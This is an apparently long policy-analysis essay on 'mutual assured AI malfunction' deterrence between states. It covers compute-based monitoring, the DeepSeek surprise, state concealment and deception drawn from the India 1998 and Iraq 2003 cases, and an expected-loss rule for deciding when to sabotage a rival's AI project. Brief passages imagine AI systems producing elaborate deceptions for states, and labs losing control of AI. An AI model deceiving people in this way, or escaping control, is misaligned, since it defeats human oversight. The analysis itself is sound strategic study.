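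Experts disagree about how much compute DeepSeek used. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, note that many experts reject its claim to have trained its V3 model for only $6 million. Skeptics mentioned in the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek* suspected that the company had used more computing power than it admitted. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* concludes that DeepSeek used its hardware efficiently but still needed highly sophisticated chips, which it got through gaps in American export controls. The Japan Times (2025) reported that a senior American official also accused DeepSeek of trying to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

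If DeepSeek's account is accurate, compute was a poor guide to what the company could do. If the skeptics are right, compute may have been a better guide, but outsiders had undercounted it. In either case, a government that judged China's progress by estimating its compute would have underestimated that progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues also support their view with analyses that found a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. This is a good reason to think that a state with a thousandth of its rival's compute isn't about to overtake it. The correlation is much less helpful for comparing two leading states whose compute differs by a factor of two or three, because better algorithms could make up that difference.

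The surprise was also partly a failure of attention. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, notes that Chinese media had published detailed profiles of the company since 2023, including its pursuit of AGI. Private analysts had written about the company, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the fall of 2024. What American intelligence agencies knew remains classified. But senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, so any warning apparently did not reach or persuade them.

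R1 was not close to any threshold for sabotage. It roughly matched a model that an American company already had, so the United States could learn of it late without much harm. R1 exceeded the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement, so that limit would have covered it if anyone had been able to observe the training run. The case is therefore stronger evidence against using compute to estimate how near a rival is to a later threshold, such as a recursion, than against compute thresholds in general.

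Arnold sensibly proposes that governments monitor algorithms, talent and energy as well as hardware, but algorithms are harder to observe than buildings. A researcher can describe an important new training method in a short message and test it on chips the company already uses for something else. Barnett and Scher also worry about post-training, the further training that developers give to a finished model. If a small amount could make an existing model dangerous, other states might get no early warning.

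### Speed, dispersal and provocation

A state that watches the right indicators might still get the information too late. Arnold worries that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before rivals clearly understood what had happened. Intelligence takes time to collect, translate and check, and it goes out of date faster when research speeds up. If a recursion made research ten times faster, a report that took a month to reach a head of government would miss as much progress as used to take ten months.

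Development is also spread across many companies and sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, and several more in allied European countries. American intelligence agencies have fewer well-known targets in China, but Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the government and the country's extensive domestic surveillance. One state could therefore have much better intelligence on its rival than the other.

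Monitoring is probably easier at present than the number of laboratories implies, because recursion on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would need a great deal of compute, and few companies have that much. A watching state could concentrate on those companies, but it might then overlook a newcomer. DeepSeek, for example, had looked to some observers like a hedge fund's side project.

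Dispersal would be a more serious problem if developers no longer needed large sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, warns that training spread over many smaller clusters is increasingly successful. If each cluster were too small for satellites to detect reliably, a state could assemble a large project from sites that looked like ordinary buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect such projects without revealing the projects' secrets. Arnold objects that these inspectors do not yet exist and might arrive only after AI development had passed the critical thresholds.

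Arnold also argues that spying can provoke the rival. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's espionage, but botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation. In AI, a spy who learns how far a rival has advanced may also learn how to catch up. Arnold doubts that either side would accept this for the sake of stability.

In their escalation ladder, Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of model weights one rung above spying, alongside covert attacks on training runs. An intruder might use the same access for all three. A company that found foreign hackers in its network might not know whether they had come to watch, steal or prepare for sabotage, and its government might assume the worst. Once discovered, the watching state could also lose its best source of information when the two governments most needed to understand each other.

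### The security paradox

MAIM also requires a developer's security to keep terrorists out but let rival governments in, as Barnett and Scher point out. The models spread to people whom nobody can deter if security is too weak, but rival governments cannot tell whether the developer has crossed a threshold if it is too strong.

In 2025 the leading companies may have been somewhere between these extremes. Brundage cites RAND research that found the companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers. Anthropic had recently claimed to be protected against sophisticated non-state attackers. This situation would suit MAIM fairly well, since governments could break into the companies' systems but most criminals could not.

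Security seems unlikely to stay at that level. Companies want to protect their secrets from foreign governments as well as criminals. AI is also making advanced attacks easier for small groups, so defenses that keep criminals out will increasingly have to resist the methods states use. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend stronger information security to keep model weights away from terrorists, which could also make it harder for rival states to watch.

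Brundage suggests that the United States and China might each want the other's AI systems to be secure against both countries, just as each would generally prefer the other to have secure control of its nuclear weapons. The comparison is persuasive for theft and tampering. But a state can count its rival's missile silos without breaking into the command system, and it would have no similar way to detect a recursion from outside.

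A developer could try to protect its model weights strictly while leaving rivals able to learn how it organizes its research. This would ease the paradox, because thieves mainly need the weights and a watching state mainly needs to know who is doing the work. However, the internal messages that reveal who is doing the work would often also contain ideas for better algorithms, which companies are unlikely to leave unprotected on purpose. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could instead agree to allow each other certain kinds of monitoring, so that watching would not depend on weak security.

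### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

An important capability can exist for some time before the public hears of it. On December 5, for example, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government promptly but are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

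VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the companies and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work.

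The ability to break a rival's encryption would be valuable to any government, and AI models were making progress towards it for months without any public sign. Satellite images would have shown the same datacenters as before. Tests of the companies' released models might have missed the progress, since the discoveries came from unreleased ones. A foreign government that had chosen this capability as its threshold and relied on public information would have learned of the discoveries only when American agencies disclosed them on December 2.

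Even then, it would have struggled to judge how serious they were. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure of the danger. Rumors had spread beforehand that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. Anthropic had also announced a separate theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. An outsider would have had to distinguish the real discovery from the rumor and from a result of much less practical importance.

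Despite the public silence, foreign intelligence agencies might have learned of the work in the summer through a well-placed spy. Several companies and at least two government bodies knew about it, and VandeHei reports that some American officials feared China could steal it. The companies have since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. These precautions against theft are reasonable, but they would also make it harder for a rival to check what the models can do.

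The case also suggests that a government could monitor a rival at the same level by testing its own best unreleased models and assuming the rival has found similar abilities. Two companies made such discoveries independently, so a third developer with similar models might make them too. Such testing requires no spying and provokes nobody. But it works only while the two sides are close in capability, and the threat of sabotage is meant for a rival that is pulling far ahead.

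## Concealment, deception and false signals by the watched state

Intelligence agencies would struggle to follow a rival's AI program even if the rival did not try to mislead them. A rival that knows which signs the agencies look for can also suppress those signs or produce them on purpose.

Suppose a government faces 1,000 similar situations, and in 100 of them the rival has crossed the threshold. The government's indicator appears in 90 of those 100 cases and in 90 of the other 900. When the indicator appears, the chance that the rival has crossed the threshold is 50%, and when it doesn't, the chance is about 1%.

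If the rival learns of the indicator and hides it in most of the real cases, so that it appears in only 20 of the 100, the government misses 80% of crossings instead of 10%. The indicator's absence then offers little reassurance, because the chance of a crossing is still 9%, compared with the 10% the government would have assumed without looking. If the rival instead fakes the indicator in half of the innocent cases, only 17% of alarms are correct, but the indicator's absence still lowers the chance of a crossing to about 2%.

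Four kinds of manipulation matter most for AI deterrence.

| Manipulation | Likely motive | Direct effect | Effect once the watching state suspects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watched state hides progress | Avoiding sabotage | More missed warnings | More false alarms, because silence looks like concealment |
| The watched state overstates progress | Gaining leverage | More false alarms | More missed warnings, because real progress looks like boasting |
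| The watched state presents a strategic project as commercial | Avoiding sabotage while using ordinary chips and staff | More missed warnings | More false alarms about genuine businesses |
| A third party plants evidence | Provoking a strike | More false alarms | More missed warnings, because honest sources lose credibility |

Suspicion tends to cause the opposite error from the deception itself, so even a failed deception can do damage.

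### Reasons to hide progress and reasons to announce it

Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that it would be rational for a state that fears sabotage to understate its progress. The rival will attack if it thinks the state is close to superintelligence, so the state gains by appearing further away. A complacent rival may also develop AI more slowly, which would help the state win the race. Arnold expects such propaganda to work best alongside secrecy and counterespionage, especially if advanced AI helps to design it. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise imagine AI systems producing deceptions elaborate enough to hide a state's intentions or capabilities.

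If Arnold is right, MAIM partly undermines itself, because a more credible threat of sabotage gives a state more reason to hide whatever would provoke it. Arnold adds that this deception would be destabilizing, particularly if the rival discovered it.

Concealment does not prove that a state has crossed a threshold. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND lists concealment and deception among the ordinary defenses against a preventive attack, because hidden targets are harder to hit. A state that intended to respect its rival's threshold might still hide its datacenters in case the rival made a mistake.

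Companies have strong reasons to announce their progress, since doing so attracts customers, researchers and investors. Mueller points out that they have more influence than the American government over what people believe about AGI. Governments also seek prestige. China has a public goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it would be hard to claim that lead without showing results. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, expect commercial incentives to keep breakthroughs fairly public.

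The openness of AI companies today is weak evidence about how they would behave under MAIM, because no government has yet attacked a laboratory for announcing progress. Anthropic could publish the share of its research that Claude leads without much fear that a foreign government would respond with sabotage. Companies also disclose selectively. The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026 stayed private for months, while the companies kept advertising their released models.

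Commercial publicity can also cause false alarms. When a company tells investors it is close to superintelligence, foreign intelligence agencies can hear the claim too. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival, but a government may have little control over what its companies say. The rival might then believe the companies' claims over the government's reassurances because the claims are more alarming.

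A government might also exaggerate on purpose, for instance to win concessions in negotiations. This would be dangerous under MAIM, because a claim impressive enough to win concessions might also justify an attack.

### India's nuclear tests in 1998

In late 1995, American analysts saw in satellite images that India was preparing an underground nuclear test at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, demanded that India stop. According to Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, Indian officials asked why Washington expected a test, and Wisner showed them the images. India suspended its preparations, but it had learned which activities had revealed them.

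A Hindu nationalist government took office in India in March 1998 and secretly prepared to conduct nuclear tests again. This time India avoided the signs it knew analysts looked for. Few officials knew of the plan, and diplomats assured the United States there would be no surprise tests. India also staged activity at a missile range more than a thousand miles away, and the United States reportedly concentrated its satellites there instead. The first explosions, on May 11, surprised the American government.

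India's skill at concealment only partly explains why American intelligence failed to foresee the 1998 tests. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) notes that American agencies checked the Pokhran test site regularly but not constantly, and that analysts tend to discount actions they consider irrational. An official review led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah found that the agencies were collecting more images than they could examine. It also found that they had given too little weight to the new governing party's election manifesto, which publicly promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, suggests that India's retreat from testing in 1995 may have helped convince analysts that it would not test in 1998.

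The main lesson for AI deterrence is that a state that acts on an indicator may not be able to rely on it again. Under MAIM, even a protest or a mild act of sabotage could reveal what the watching state had seen. Wisner may still have been right to show India the images, since many observers credit the protest with stopping the 1995 nuclear test, and India did not test for more than two years afterwards. But the United States lost much of its ability to detect the next attempt.

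AI development may be even harder to detect. India could hide its preparations for nuclear tests but not the explosions, which seismic stations detected at once. An intelligence recursion might never produce a comparable event, so a government that missed the preparations might not learn of its mistake until the rival used the results.

### Iraq's weapons before 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no substantial chemical stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive the nuclear program since 1991.

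Charles Duelfer, who led the investigation into Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, told a Senate committee that Saddam Hussein had been deliberately ambiguous about whether Iraq had any, mainly to deter Iran. RFE/RL reported that this ambiguity left many senior Iraqi officers unsure until late 2002 whether the weapons existed. A spy among those officers could have given Washington false information while believing it was true.

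Saddam gave a similar explanation to the FBI as a prisoner in 2004. In notes quoted by the Mail & Guardian, an agent wrote that Saddam believed Iraq "could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran". Saddam also claimed he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how America would respond to blocked inspections. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) describes his account of Iraqi history as selective, so his testimony should be treated with some caution. According to the FBI, he also fully intended to rebuild his weapons program.

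The wish to deter Iran probably explains only part of Iraq's behavior. Iraq also wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, but *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that relief was unlikely whether Iraq revealed more about its weapons or continued its denials. Iraq may also have obstructed inspectors in the 1990s to protect the organizations that guarded Saddam, which had secrets unrelated to weapons.

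American analysts had reason to expect deception because they had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear program was much more advanced than they had thought. A presidential commission concluded in *Case Study*, its 2005 chapter on Iraq, that this experience led analysts to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, rather than evidence that it did. The commission considered their initial suspicion reasonable, but over time it became a presumption that Iraq had weapons.

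Analysts then interpreted contrary evidence as further concealment. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for conventional rockets, and they matched those in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996, but some analysts called the explanation a cover story. A later CIA review, excerpted by Time, acknowledged that knowing a party has been an effective deceiver weighs heavily on how analysts judge it.

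Iraq's ambiguity was meant largely for Iran, but the United States saw it too and reached a much more dangerous conclusion. An AI power could make the same mistake if it hinted at a breakthrough to frighten a neighbor or reassure an ally. The case also shows how a missed warning can lead to a false alarm years later. A government that once overlooked a rival's progress might later assume that the rival was always hiding something, and the rival would then struggle to prove its innocence even by telling the truth.

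### Planted evidence

Some of the evidence against Iraq was invented. Almost all American information about its supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, code-named Curveball, who was a fabricator. The commission found that CIA analysts gave Curveball's reports too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. Doubts about Curveball did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell before his speech to the United Nations. The agencies also failed to authenticate documents about uranium from Niger that turned out to be forged.

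A state that wanted to provoke a war between others could exploit the same weakness by supplying evidence that analysts already expected to find, although neither case is a clear example of this. A third country might hope that the two leading AI powers would cripple each other's projects and let it catch up. Exiles might want a foreign power to attack the government they oppose. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that even rumors of a rival fortifying its datacenters could cause alarm.

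The choice of threshold affects how vulnerable a state is to planted evidence. The watching state can check a report of a large datacenter against satellite images, but internal messages or an employee's account of an intelligence recursion are much easier to invent and harder to check from outside. A state with a late threshold has to rely more on messages and accounts like these, which gives a forger more influence over its decision to attack.

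### Commercial cover and compute abroad

A strategic AI project needs little disguise if it can run in the same datacenters as a commercial service. Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so similar that states can easily hide one behind the other, and they warn that visible commercial activity could provide cover for military work. The commercial service could have real customers, and a strike on the project would interrupt their service too.

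Governments can sometimes make military and civilian technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets still launched from above ground. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that military AI could similarly run on separate networks with distinct hardware. This might distinguish AI used in weapons, but it would be less help in identifying a recursion, since a company would also want faster AI research for commercial reasons.

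Compute held abroad also makes it unclear whose program the watching state is observing. A company can own a datacenter in another country, rent chips from a foreign cloud provider, or obtain them through an intermediary. The company's home country then appears to have less compute than it can use, and the host country more. The watching state might miss a dangerous project by the home country and wrongly suspect the host.

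Hendrycks and colleagues describe a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid license and then illegally sends them on to China. The inspections and location-reporting chips they recommend could expose this transfer but not an ordinary rental, in which the chips stay where the license says. To detect a rental, the watching state would need to know who was using the chips, and the name on the contract might be that of a shell company.

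Running a project in a rented datacenter abroad also complicates a response, because sabotage would damage property in a country that might not know what its tenant was doing. The watching state could instead ask the host government to cut off access, which would be much less dangerous than an attack. But the host might refuse or warn the tenant, and the request would reveal that the watching state had identified the project.

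### Countermeasures and the price of secrecy

The obvious defense against deception is to use several indicators that a rival would find hard to fake together. A state can easily issue a misleading public statement, but to hide a large research program it might have to keep its power use, chip purchases, hiring and internal communications consistent with a smaller one. Each deception involves more people who could reveal it, and if the effort slows the research, the threat of sabotage has achieved part of its purpose even if the deception succeeds.

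The watching state's error rates also depend on how it combines its indicators. Suppose it has three independent indicators, each of which misses 30% of real crossings and gives a false alarm in 10% of innocent cases. If the state responds to any one of them, it will miss less than 3% of real crossings but raise a false alarm in 27% of innocent cases. If it waits for all three, it will raise a false alarm in only 0.1% of innocent cases but miss about two-thirds of real crossings. It could use the first rule to decide when to investigate and a rule closer to the second to decide when to attack.

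These figures hold only if the indicators fail independently, and a deliberate deception can make several fail at once. India protected its preparations against satellites, spies and intercepted communications at the same time. The commission found a similar problem in daily reports to the president, which could seem to confirm one another on a subject even when they all came from one source. It suggested requiring agencies to recall or reissue reports from sources who turn out to be fabricators, so that analysts do not keep relying on them. Clark recommends being especially suspicious of any kind of intelligence that the opponent understands well, because the opponent can use it to pass on false information.

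A watching state can also keep its list of indicators secret, so that its rival has to guess which signs to suppress and might miss one that gives it away. The same secrecy makes deterrence harder, because a rival cannot avoid a line it does not know. A state could in principle announce its threshold and conceal only the indicators, much as tax authorities publish the law but not how they choose whom to audit. But an AI company that unknowingly triggers a secret indicator might be sabotaged before it can explain, whereas a wrongly audited taxpayer can show the records and appeal.

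Secrecy is also hard to maintain once a state acts. Allies and the public will want to know why it attacked, and MIRI's draft agreement would require it to publish its reasons. A vague explanation would look like an excuse for weakening a competitor, but the detail needed to convince people might show future targets what to hide.

As a compromise, the watching state could disclose a few indicators that a harmless program could easily avoid triggering, and keep others secret. The watched state would then have some way to demonstrate restraint, and a deception based on the public list might still fail. The watching state would have to avoid treating every secret indicator as proof of guilt, since its rival could not have known to avoid triggering it. Asking the rival privately would often be a better first response than sabotage, even though the question might reveal how the watching state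 knew, as in 1995.

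## How sure a state would have to be before acting

A state monitoring a rival will rarely be certain that the rival has crossed the threshold, so it has to decide how likely a crossing must be before sabotage is worth the risk. That depends on how much the state expects to lose if it does nothing or if it attacks, and on how well the sabotage would work.

### A simple decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that the rival has crossed the threshold, and *D* the harm the watching state will suffer if the rival has and nobody intervenes. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage prevents this harm, and *K* what the state loses by acting, including through any retaliation and escalation.

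If the state does nothing, its expected loss is *pD*. If it acts, it pays *K* for certain, and it still suffers *D* if the rival had crossed the threshold and the sabotage fails. Its expected loss is then *K* + *p*(1 − *s*)*D*. Acting is the better choice when this is smaller than *pD*, which simplifies to

*p* > *K* / (*sD*)

The right-hand side is the minimum probability required for action. Suppose *K* is 1 and *D* is 10, meaning the state considers inaction after a real crossing ten times as bad as attacking. The minimum is then 11% if sabotage would work 90% of the time, and 33% if it would work only 30% of the time.

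A state must be surer before acting if its sabotage is weak, because it faces the consequences of attacking whether or not the attack works. Sabotage may be weak because it only delays the rival or because it hits the wrong target. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a state may be mistaken about which datacenter is training its rival's most advanced system, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. If an attack would succeed nine times in ten against the right datacenter, but the state is only 60% sure which one that is, *s* falls to 0.54 and the confidence the state needs before acting rises to 19%.

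A more damaging war raises the bar further. With *K* at 5 instead of 1, the bar is 56% for the strong form of sabotage. For the weak form it exceeds 100%, so even certainty would not justify an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the RAND critics of MAIM, takes a position close to this. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

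How sure a state would have to be differs for each rung of the escalation ladder. A covert cyberattack might bring a loss of only 0.1 and have a 10% chance of preventing the harm, so the state would have to be at least 10% sure before launching it. For a missile strike that brought a loss of 5 and worked 60% of the time, the state would have to be at least 83% sure.

Intelligence agencies can help estimate *p*, but *D* and *K* are largely political judgments. Governments faced a similar problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*,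 points out that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

### Treating the harm as unlimited

Beliefs about *D* can change what officials are willing to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to recommend an American response to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is worrying because officials with this belief would need less certainty before acting, and they might also leave out some of the people who would question the evidence.

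If *D* rises from 10 to 100, the bar for strong sabotage falls from 11% to 1.1%. At 1,000 it is about 0.1%, and if *D* has no limit, the bar falls to zero. Any chance of a crossing would then justify an attack. Since no government can completely rule out a secret project, it would have a reason to attack almost every country with a large datacenter, including its allies. The reasoning goes wrong well before *D* becomes unlimited.

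Crossing a threshold may not always lead to disaster. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and sometimes that might not be workable. If only half of all crossings led to the feared outcome, the average harm would be half as large, and the level of certainty needed to act would be twice as high.

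The other mistake is to treat *D* as unlimited while leaving *K* at an ordinary size. A government that thinks losing the race would end the country should also consider whether the attack could do so. An attack on a nuclear power has some chance, *q*, of starting a general war. If that war would be as bad as the rival's superintelligence, *K* is at least *qD*, and the bar cannot fall below *q*/*s* however large *D* becomes. If *q* is 5%, the bar is at least 6% for strong sabotage and 17% for weak sabotage.

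### What an alarm is worth

To use the rule, a state has to estimate a probability from its evidence. The numbers in the example below are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for a real AI program.

Suppose that before looking at the evidence, the state thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has crossed the threshold. Its indicator appears in 80% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 such situations, the rival has crossed the threshold in 50, and the indicator appears in 40 of them. It also appears in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, so after an alarm, the probability that the rival has crossed the threshold is about 30%.

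A state with a bar of 11% would act on that alarm, even though such alarms are false about 70% of the time. This follows from the rule, because a state that believes a missed crossing is ten times as bad as an attack should accept more than two unnecessary attacks for each necessary one. A government might still struggle to explain this to its own public, or to a rival it had attacked by mistake.

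A second, equally accurate indicator would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. Both would appear in 32 of the 50 real cases but in only 9 or 10 of the 950 innocent ones, so the probability that a case with both indicators is real would rise to about 77%.

A second indicator adds much less when it is related to the first. An agency might intercept a message claiming that AIs now run a laboratory's research, then hear the same thing from an employee who had read that message. Suppose that, after the first indicator appears, the second follows in 90% of real cases and 70% of innocent ones. The second then raises the probability from 30% to only 35%. If the agency treated the two as independent, it would report 77%, and a government that required 50% would attack over a suspicion that was probably wrong. American agencies had a similar problem with their reports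 on Iraq.

The starting probability matters as much as the indicators. An official who began at 1% instead of 5% would put the probability after one alarm at about 7%, below the 11% threshold for acting. One who began at 20% would put it at 67%. Both could read the evidence correctly and still disagree about whether to attack. For missile launches or nuclear tests, analysts have decades of past cases to base a starting figure on, but there has never been an intelligence recursion.

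### False alarms and missed warnings

Arnold's article in AI Frontiers describes a state that receives signs of an imminent breakthrough and can either wait for clearer information or attack at once. Either choice may be a mistake. The table lists the terms of the decision rule and the consequences Arnold describes.

| | The rival has crossed the threshold | The rival has not crossed it |
|---|---|---|
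| **The state attacks** | It may stop the rival, at the risk of retaliation. Expected loss: *K* + (1 − *s*)*D* | False alarm: it provokes retaliation and escalation for nothing. Loss: *K* |
| **The state waits** | Missed warning: the rival may gain global dominance. Loss: *D* | Nothing happens. Loss: 0 |

Arnold's example of a missed warning is an American failure to notice that China had adopted a powerful new model architecture. Arnold thinks that a missed warning could be existential, and that a state might therefore consider retaliation the lesser danger. But Arnold also says that overestimating a rival could be existential.

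Under the rule, a state has to estimate how likely a false alarm and a missed warning are, and whether an attack would work, before deciding whether to act. Even if missing a real warning would be terrible, the state has little reason to attack if sabotage would probably fail, because it would then suffer both the war and the rival's dominance.

This table continues the example of 1,000 situations to show the trade-off between the errors more clearly. It assumes that *K* is 1, *D* is 10, and the two indicators are independent.

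| Policy | Attacks after a real crossing | Attacks on an innocent rival | Crossings left unanswered | Total cost if *s* is 0.9 | Total cost if *s* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 0 | 0 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Attack when the first indicator appears | 40 | 95 | 10 | 275 | 515 |
| Attack only when both appear | 32 | about 10 | 18 | about 254 | about 446 |

Attacking on one alarm is much better for the watching state than never attacking if sabotage works well, but slightly worse if sabotage is weak. In both cases, waiting for the second indicator is better than attacking on one alarm. It avoids about 85 attacks on an innocent rival, though it leaves eight more crossings unanswered.

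Waiting helps here because the absence of the second indicator is also evidence. If the first appears and the second does not, the probability drops from 30% to 9%, below even the lower bar. A state that attacked immediately when it could have checked for the second indicator would be acting without information that might have changed its decision.

### Burdette and Demelash's framework

The decision rule concerns what a state should do, given its own estimates. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine what states are likely to do. They study three scenarios and conclude that the probability of preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. They also find that such a war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the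 Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the four variables in that later version in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025). They are the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of preventive strategies, their costs, and whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable.

Burdette and Demelash strongly emphasize the shift in power. They think an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to build it. In the decision rule, these beliefs increase *D*. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may expect to catch up, and the pressure to attack is weaker.

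Effectiveness and cost correspond to *s* and *K*. How much they matter for AI depends partly on how developers build it. If AGI requires enormous concentrations of compute, an attacker has a few vital targets, and Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened datacenters with spare capacity. This would make preventive attacks less tempting, but it would also weaken MAIM, which relies on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Dispersed datacenters would also be harder to monitor, so a state that still attacked might do so on worse evidence.

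The rule has no separate term for the inevitability of conflict, which includes the fear that a stronger rival will make extreme demands without going to war. The United States would probably not bomb British datacenters even if it were certain that Britain was close to superintelligence, because it would not expect Britain to use its new power against Americans. One can include this expectation in *D* by multiplying the harm a rival could do by the chance that it would do it. A hostile relationship therefore reduces how sure a state must be before acting, even if nothing has changed in either country's laboratories.

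The finding about monopolies is awkward for MAIM because it implies that a state that already has AGI is more likely to attack than one that has fallen behind. This is plausibly because AGI would make its owner's attacks more effective and retaliation easier to survive. However, the finding concerns military action, and MAIM also includes covert sabotage. A state might well disrupt a rival's training run when it would not use military force.

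*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's AI program, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity". Still, they think either might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

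That exception depends largely on the word "evidently". Clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would bring *p* close to one, but a watching state may never get it. A government that expects only ambiguous evidence must either set a low threshold or accept that it will probably not act.

Clark sees another dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI could become may help them prepare, but it may also persuade them that a preventive attack is worthwhile. Keeping quiet is also dangerous because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the complacency that makes preventive war less likely may also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

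### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule assumes that a state chooses once, on fixed evidence, between attacking and doing nothing. In practice, a state can often investigate further before deciding. Waiting for the second indicator was worthwhile in the example, which assumed that the delay would not change the chance of successful sabotage. If the delay cut that chance from 90% to below about 83%, the state would do better to attack on the first alarm. A state therefore has to weigh the value of more information against how quickly its chance of success is falling.

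An attack also affects later decisions. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage would remain possible, since each side would strengthen its defenses and the number of methods that still worked might fall to zero. Suppose a state used its best method on a false alarm, and its chance of success next time fell from 90% to 30%. It would then have to be 33% sure of a crossing before acting, up from 11%, and a single alarm would no longer be enough. The harm from the mistake would include losing a method the state might need against a real crossing.

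The rule also leaves out the rival's reasoning. In the example, a state that attacks on the first indicator would attack a restrained rival 10% of the time and a racing rival 80% of the time, so the rival has a strong reason to hold back. If the watching state sets *D* at 100, its bar falls to 1.1%. The probability of a crossing is about 1.2% even when the first indicator does not appear, so the state would attack whatever it saw, and the rival would gain no safety from restraint. A very low bar can therefore remove the incentive on which deterrence depends, even if it looks cautious to the state that sets it.

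Greater fear of disaster might not make the rival more cautious either. In the AGI race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the severity of a shared catastrophe does not affect the point at which a state deploys its AGI. A state that waits does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because its competitor may go ahead anyway. If this is right, growing alarm about superintelligence could make a state more willing to attack its rival without making the rival less willing to race.

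The watched state does not have to wait to be attacked, either. Arnold describes a spiral in which each state thinks the other will strike if its own program seems close to superintelligence, and so considers striking first. Each can apply the same rule, with *p* as the chance that the other is about to attack. When one government prepares, the other raises its estimate of *p* and prepares too, which raises the first government's estimate. The estimates can then rise past both thresholds even though neither laboratory has done anything new.

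The two governments might prefer a bargain to sabotage or preventive action. Burdette and Demelash draw on James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, which asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war. One of Fearon's answers is that a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. A state on the verge of superintelligence would have an extreme form of this problem, because its rival might have no way to enforce the promise once the state had the system.

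## The time between warning and response

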